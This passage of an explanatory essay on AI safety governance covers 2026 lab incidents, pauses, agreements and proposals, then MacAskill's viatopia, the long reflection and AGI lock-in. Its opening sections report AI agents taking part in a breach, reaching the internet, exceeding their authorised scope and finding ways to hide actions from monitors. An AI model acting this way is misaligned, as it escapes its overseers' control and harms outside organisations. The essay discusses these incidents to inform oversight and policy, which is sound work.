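Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also isolated the workloads more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

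Several other pauses and delays followed in 2026, for different reasons:

| What the company held back | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach | Resumed after two weeks, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: work on Astra below the new security standard | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Resumed in stages as workloads met the standard |
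| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the evidence about Astra | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access in September | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Still held back in mid-November |
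| Anthropic: initial training of its next leading model | A wish to improve security and alignment first; no incident, according to the company | Moved from November to January |

The September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient to release Astra. During the pause that followed, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training without internet access. The company also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use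 while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI has since turned some of these lessons into general rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. The company no longer relies on containment alone at any stage. OpenAI wrote these safeguards in advance too, but after seeing how the earlier ones failed.

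Companies have also begun to let outsiders check their work. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. METR and Redwood Research had already done a pilot review at OpenAI. They reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

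On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its word.

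On 30 November, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and would limit how far capabilities may grow without matching progress on safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days.

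Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

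OpenAI made its own proposal within hours, suggesting shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Society could raise these limits as confidence in safety methods grew, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each one. OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It left open how anyone would enforce them.

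Perplexity gives a definite number, unlike Anthropic's tests of biological danger. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement that comes from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while staying within a perplexity limit. A good threshold has to be both easy to measure and closely related to the danger, and neither company has found one yet.

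### Did the texts or the incidents do the work?

Some evidence suggests that written thresholds led companies to do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Anthropic says that it developed better classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology. Neither company was responding to a disaster. OpenAI also restricted work on Astra the day after its evaluators concluded that the model might be Critical, which would have been much less likely if nobody had defined "Critical" beforehand. Other companies wrote texts similar to the first ones, and legislators drew on them.

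Critics can answer that the written rules worked while complying with them cost little. Anthropic said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. When it expected the next levels to cost far more, it removed the promise to pause. EU legislators postponed duties before companies had to bear the expense. OpenAI's framework had been in force for more than two years when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI thoroughly monitored and isolated its research systems only afterwards. On this reading, the incidents created pressure to act that the written rules had not.

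The second reading fits the largest changes better, but the two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the breach on 20 July and announced its concerns about Astra 18 days later, on 7 August. Nobody knows whether it would have taken the Astra results as seriously without the breach. The framework may also have helped OpenAI respond to the breach, since the company already had people, tests and procedures for dangerous models.

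Anthropic's delay doesn't fit either reading well. The company held back its next model nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It says no incident prompted the delay, and no published threshold seems to have required it. But Amodei had been arguing since September that the whole industry should slow down, after a summer in which Axios reported that models from several companies had escaped their safeguards during testing. An incident at one company may influence decisions at another even when neither company's policy mentions it.

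None of these events was a catastrophe, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The Hugging Face breach met all the conditions for learning from error, but an incident in which an AI hid its actions or took lasting control would not.

Luck could also explain the safe record so far, as it could for the American technologies that Morone and Woodhouse studied. If there is a 50% chance that the safeguards remove all danger and a 50% chance that they do nothing, and the chance of catastrophe over a given period without them is 10%, then a safe period raises the probability that they work to only about 53%.

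The pauses have been short, too. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a company that makes no progress for two weeks falls behind a steadily advancing rival by a factor of 1.08. The factor rises to 1.27 after six weeks and to eight after a year. The real losses were probably smaller, because the companies continued other work. Even so, InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of a competitive disadvantage and said it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

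It is therefore still unclear whether any developer would stop for many months with a rival close behind, whatever it had written beforehand. Anthropic may give a partial answer soon. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

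## Can people plan for correction now and make the safeguard permanent later?

The pauses of 2026 gave AI companies a few weeks or months to repair particular safeguards. Some writers want people to use such time to start building a society that is good at finding and correcting its own mistakes, and to let that society decide later what should become permanent.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has developed a version of this middle position. In *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that superintelligence will change the world too fast and on too large a scale for people to "just muddle through". He expects that without a positive aim, markets and rivalry between states will decide the outcome, and he sees little reason to think it will be anywhere near as good as it could be. But he thinks it would be a mistake to choose a final state for society now. He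 proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a halfway stage that leaves society well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

### What a viatopia is

MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means deciding what the ideal society looks like and aiming for it. Since Plato, people have confidently described perfect societies whose flaws were obvious to later generations. He expects our descendants to find today's utopias abhorrent too.

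He also contrasts it with Popper's piecemeal engineering, in which reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time. In a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he compares piecemeal engineering to a "hill-climbing" algorithm, which always takes a small step upwards. A walker who followed that rule in the Alps would stop at the top of the first hillock, because every path to a higher peak begins by going down.

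MacAskill likes much about piecemeal reform, but he thinks superintelligence will create many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to rank them. They may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and more secure first. A reformer who looks only for the next improvement might choose the earlier cures and lose something much more important.

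His alternative relies on the idea that people can often recognise a good stopping place without knowing their final destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground to look around. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that whole societies have similar goods. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to gain from trade, enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition, and very low catastrophic risk.

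MacAskill adds some conditions that would help a society to steer. A wide variety of futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and they should deliberate in ways that let better arguments win over time. Their decisions should help them achieve what they value as fully as possible. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This last condition already requires a kind of safeguard, so under his proposal a society that delays choosing a destination still has to protect its means of choosing one from the start.

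MacAskill also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Expected value here is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by the probabilities that a very intelligent and well-informed observer would give them.

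For example, suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. A society certain to reach a pleasant but limited future worth 30 does not. Neither does a society with a 70% chance of the best outcome, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible outcome worth −300, because its expected value is only 40.

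By this definition, a viatopia could still have almost an even chance of extinction, so a society could meet the definition without having a real long-term safeguard. MacAskill's list of conditions is stricter because it includes very low catastrophic risk. The definition is also of little practical use, because nobody today knows the observer's probabilities.

### Would people know one when they saw it?

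David Mathers, a commenter on the forum, asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. If they are just as bad, he argued, switching to viatopia would be useless or even harmful.

MacAskill's examples suggest that choosing a stopping place takes less knowledge than choosing a destination. But people know that education helps teenagers because they have watched millions grow up, and they have no such experience of societies going through the arrival of superintelligence. This objection is weaker for some items on the list than for others. A low risk of extinction serves nearly every aim, since people have to survive to correct their mistakes, but technology and abundance serve whoever controls them.

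Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill discussed power in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, where he opposed putting one person or a very small group in charge, even to get through a dangerous period. He argued that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, that people who rise to absolute power are often worse than average, and that once in power they meet few equals who will argue with them. If governments are going to build superintelligence, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States alone. Each member would want the AI's constitution to stop the AI from helping another member's leader seize power.

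If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. But the chance of at least one doing so would be 67%, so the coalition must be able to keep working after a member becomes authoritarian.

Another commenter, Simon, asked for examples of where MacAskill's advice would differ from a piecemeal reformer's, since reformers already care about prosperity and safety. A good example is the ownership of other star systems. The lack of a rule about who may claim them harms nobody today, so a reformer looking for urgent evils would leave the matter alone. Someone aiming for viatopia would want to prevent a first-come, first-served race, because the winners might keep what they took forever. The difference is smaller for dangers that people already recognise, such as engineered pandemics, and for reformers who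 follow Lindblom's later work, which allowed speculation about the distant future as a supplement to small steps.

Simon thought markets might be the best route to viatopia, if governments broke up monopolies, taxed harmful side effects and redistributed income. Toby Ord warned against relying on markets alone. Economic theory shows that ideal markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but even then one person could be extremely rich while billions remained poor. Simon agreed that redistribution was an important part of the proposal. In a world with AI, redistribution would require a government that still had reasons to do it.

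Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk and philosophy, questioned the condition that better arguments should win. People strongly disagree about which arguments are better, and he thinks most lack the ability and philosophical training to reflect on their values well. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. In his view, people need a breakthrough in understanding how to answer philosophical questions, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

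That standard is very demanding, and societies have improved without meeting it. Parliaments abolished slavery while philosophers still disagreed about the foundations of ethics. But abolition didn't have to settle any question permanently. Dai's objection is much stronger against a society that is about to act irreversibly on its conclusions.

### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

Viatopia is a more general version of the *long reflection*, an idea that MacAskill and Ord promoted earlier. In the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time working out what a flourishing society would be. It would put off ambitious, irreversible projects such as settling the galaxy. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary of proposed lengths, ranging from centuries to millions of years.

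Hanson's objection, as quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of his post, starts from the premise that societies normally change through many small local choices that point the same way. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost. For example, cars spread without anyone voting to rebuild every city around them. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world authority would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks this would deserve to be called "world government".

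He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who had spent their lives in a static world of discussion might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going by refusing to agree. If ten groups each had a veto, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to end it, the chance of ending it would be about 11%.

Ord has since answered that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had suggested banning all new technology and choices. They wanted to hold back radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, until people had found that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer way. This answers much of the objection, since governments can restrict a few technologies without controlling where people build roads. But the slow changes Hanson described could still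 make the reflection drift. Gradual disempowerment, for example, could alter the values of the people doing the reflecting. Preventing such ordinary changes would require the kind of government Hanson fears.

One participant in the forum discussion suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse but forbidding those that nobody could reverse even in principle. The reply was that this distinction depends on how much effort and coordination people are willing to count, and that it isn't clear any choice other than total extinction is irreversible.

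Part of the dispute is about values. Hanson wrote that he would prefer unrestricted competition among uploaded minds to an endless reflection. He also wasn't confident that the rules people adopted after reflecting would make the future better. Several of his critics see that competition as one of the disasters the reflection is meant to prevent.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the further worry that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. People often learn what they value by living with something new. A student may train for ten years to become a doctor and discover in her first month of work that she hates it. She might not have learned this by thinking more beforehand.

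In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), Dai proposed a different name and emphasis. He thinks "reflection" wrongly implies that people have merely lacked the time to think. In his view, humans are themselves unsafe, so they can't safely build or oversee powerful AI, or serve as the model for its values. Among other flaws, he thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, fail to notice this, and have a hidden concern with status. Correcting these flaws might take very long and might fail. Humans have somehow made progress on them over long periods, and his main hope is that they may continue if nobody gains the power to stop them for good.

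Ord saw this as part of the same project. He had always imagined the long reflection happening before superintelligence, with help from narrower and safer tools such as theorem provers. Ideally, he would give it thousands of years. MacAskill thinks superintelligence could do so much of the thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time.

In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord and Dai disagree about the order of events. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good defences against new ones before people settle down to think. Dai doubts that anyone can secure humanity until the correction is mostly finished, because flawed people may go wrong or end the process early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, people can't complete the safeguard before correcting themselves, and have to improve it as the correction proceeds.

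### Ways to buy time

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay, Tristan Katz, thought the priority should be to delay superintelligence. He compared the essay to describing a good nuclear future just before the invention of the bomb, without adding that it would be best to wait until people could avoid a catastrophe.

MIRI researchers proposed such a delay in a 2025 draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track AI chips and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence by other means. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

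The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the proposal, but the limit on computing would soon fail without it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after ten years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes about 1,000 times as much computing power.

A halt of this kind leaves the permanent safeguard undecided and gives people time to work on it by trial and error. But the halt is also a safeguard, and somebody has to design it in advance. For example, inspectors can't notice that chips are missing unless they already know where the chips are. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt. Dai's question about any pause, "until when, and for what purpose?", also needs an answer. If nobody can say what evidence would show that it was safe to continue, governments may end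 the halt too early or never end it, as Hanson feared for the long reflection.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting much smaller. When AI starts to improve very rapidly, the leading country could pause its most advanced work for a month. With better information and better AI advice than anyone has today, its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several. Similarly, representatives of all countries could meet for a month to write a constitution for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. If they needed more time, they could adopt a temporary constitution for one year and then renegotiate. MacAskill thinks this approach is radical but, unlike a pause lasting centuries, not completely out of reach.

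The plan works only if people use a little time to discover that they need more. A pause that must keep being renewed is also fragile. Even if leaders have a 99% chance of extending it each month, it has an 89% chance of lasting a year but only a 30% chance of lasting ten. A pause that continues until everyone agrees to end it could instead last too long, because any one party can refuse to end it. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar choice when they decided which cuts would take effect if governments couldn't agree on an alternative.

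A commenter also pointed out that people who want faster progress may oppose even a one-month pause once they hear that its supporters hope to extend it. He didn't want to hide that hope, but thought it would make a coalition harder to build.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, responds to people who want to pause only when AI reaches human level, either because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then or because such an AI could help with safety research. He accepts that an international pause would be hard to arrange now, but expects it to be harder later. That seems likely, since human-level AI would be worth far more to the companies and armies that had it, and a government that cheated would gain more. MacAskill's month-long pause would have to begin around when AI reaches human level. MacAskill thinks the leading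 country could pause that long without losing its lead, which is plausible only if the lead is longer than a month and the country knows it.

### How AI could preserve an institution

If people gain time, they will eventually have to decide whether to try to make anything permanent. The record of constitutions suggests that they would fail, since half of constitutions last no more than 19 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could change this.

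Governments have fallen because foreign armies invaded, leaders died and their successors had other ideas, new technology favoured new values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. A regime with loyal AI and no serious rival could remove all these causes.

It would begin by storing its founders' values. Unlike a written constitution, a stored mind could answer questions the founders never considered. The mind might be a copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. Keeping several copies protects the record against random damage. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing before the next check, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in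 100 million. Storing the copies in different places protects the record against fires and earthquakes.

The regime would then need AIs to act on those values. Human officials always have other desires, whereas an aligned AI could work only for the institution's goals. But an AI that learns from experience might slowly change its aims. To prevent this, the institution could regularly have an unchanged copy of the original AI judge what its successors were doing. The copy's answer might depend on how someone described the situation, so the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case. A majority vote would remove errors that affected only a minority of them.

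Voting among copies wouldn't help if new experience changed them all in the same way. A very cautious institution could respond by keeping its AIs away from any argument that might change their minds or, in the extreme, by stopping all progress in philosophy. That would make it stable, but it would no longer be able to discover its own moral mistakes.

Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already dominated the world, it could prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The paper concludes that such an institution could last for at least millions of years. The authors think it is more likely than not that it could survive for trillions of years, with contact with aliens the most likely interruption.

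These claims are about what people could do, and the authors say much less about what people will do. All the claims assume that someone learns to align AI. The authors are more confident about storing information and defending the institution than about keeping its AIs loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. If people fail at alignment but keep building stronger systems, the authors expect misaligned AI to take control, so failure wouldn't bring back a world in which institutions come and go.

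The same methods could preserve a good safeguard or a tyranny. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests it might be good to have an institution that resists all changes except those made in a few approved ways, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, people could permanently ban abolishing elections and let elections decide everything else, which would fix the procedure but leave other rules open to correction. This would also help keep bad and inflexible values from becoming permanent later. But the votes and reflection would have to stay honest, and advanced AI could corrupt them without changing the rules.

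### How temporary power becomes permanent

MacAskill discusses that danger in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks events within our lifetimes could affect how good civilisation is for as long as it lasts. He estimates that about a third of the present variance in the value of the long-term future will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. In Forethought's summary of the same work, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a greater than 1 in 3 chance that a very rapid, AI-driven increase in technological ability will begin within ten years.

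An AI could make values last by enforcing a constitution. The AI's owners could consult its original version whenever a dispute arose, as if the United States Supreme Court could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant. MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind and giving the copies every position in the government, the police and the army.

A regime might not need much force to stay in power. If most new minds are AIs, whoever designs them can choose what they want, so a dictator could create a population that sincerely approves of him. Such voters could have free elections and never vote for change. Even without a dictator, parents and governments might give new minds the moral views of the day, and so remove one of the ways societies have improved. People might also alter themselves; a religious believer, for example, could make himself permanently unable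 to doubt.

Permanence could also come from a balance of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whichever groups claim them first may hold them indefinitely. A few hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small craft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light, so groups might make their claims soon after the technology exists.

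None of these changes guarantees permanence on its own. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. Rivals and rebels end most dictatorships before old age does. The argument therefore depends on AI also stopping rivals and rebels.

A regime could also become permanent in stages. A world government that can almost certainly hold on to power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling and the regime has a 5% chance of falling in each one, regardless of its length, it has a 60% chance of completing ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone has the technology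 for a permanent regime.

MacAskill's gradual route to viatopia works by the same process. Jacob Watts, commenting on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, noticed that a world whose constitution lasts a month, then a year, and then longer is slowly locking itself in. He also pointed out that rulers who extend their own power have a constant motive, while people who extend a period of reflection may change their minds about it. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the length of an extension, and would learn more by checking whether opponents are as able to end the arrangement after each renewal as they were before it.

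### When should people stop correcting?

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Imagine a group working on a permanent safeguard. If the group fixed the design today, it would have a 40% chance of being right. Correction reduces the remaining chance of error by about 5% a year, so after t years the chance that the design is right is

1 − 0.6e^(−0.05t)

While the group waits, there is a constant yearly risk h of an irreversible catastrophe, and the chance of surviving until year t is e^(−ht). Locking in the design ends this risk, but if the design is wrong, nobody can ever repair it. The chance of success is the chance of surviving until then multiplied by the chance that the design is right:

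success = e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.6e^(−0.05t))

The group should wait as long as the chance of being right grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk, h. That growth is 7.5% a year at the start, because correction adds 3 percentage points a year to a chance of 40%. After 20 years it has fallen to 1.4%, since fewer errors are left to find. If h is below 7.5%, the best time to stop is when growth equals risk, at t = 20 × ln(0.6 + 0.03/h) years. If h is higher, the group should lock in the design immediately.

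| Yearly risk while waiting | Best time to lock in | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | After about 68 years | 92% |
| 1% | After about 26 years | 64% |
| 5% | After just under 4 years | 42% |
| 10% | At once | 40% |

At a risk of 1%, the exact date matters little, since locking in after either 15 or 40 years would give about 62%. Waiting 100 years would give 37%, which is worse than not waiting. At a risk of 5%, even perfect timing adds less than 2 percentage points to the 40% available today, while reducing the risk to 1% adds more than 20. In this model, making the waiting period safer, whether by a halt or by Buterin's defensive technologies, helps much more than finding the ideal moment to end it.

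The model doesn't account for changes in the yearly risk and the speed of learning over time. AI advisers might help people find errors faster, or gradual disempowerment might leave nobody in a position to look for them. Some errors might also survive any amount of correction, as Dai fears. The model treats every design as either perfect or worthless, although a flawed safeguard might still prevent extinction. If people could lock in only part of the design and keep correcting the rest, they would lose less by acting early.

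The group also has to know how good its design is. Suppose it thinks the design already has an 80% chance of being right, when the true chance is 40%. It will then see much less to gain from waiting, and will lock in immediately if the yearly risk is above 1.25%. If the risk is 2%, it will accept a 40% chance of success when waiting about 15 years would have raised that to 53%. So Dai's complaint that people don't notice their own incompetence matters as much here as the incompetence itself.

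The model's most important omission is that the wrong party may lock in first. In the model, a single group is free to choose when to lock in, but the real world has several governments and companies with different aims. If there is a 4% chance each year that a rival will impose a permanent order the group considers disastrous, the group has to add this to the 1% risk of catastrophe, and its best waiting time drops from 26 years to less than 4. Its rivals can make the same calculation, and each one that hurries gives the others a reason to hurry more. They could all end up locking in designs they know are poor, even though they would all have preferred to wait.

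An agreement not to lock anything in would remove that pressure if each side could trust the others to keep it. Forethought describes how two countries might establish that trust by building their military and police AIs to obey a shared treaty, which need not be permanent. Each country would have to inspect the other's AIs closely enough to be sure they would obey the treaty. Researchers can't yet determine an AI's aims from its internal workings with that certainty, so for now the countries would have to rely on cruder checks, such as counting chips.
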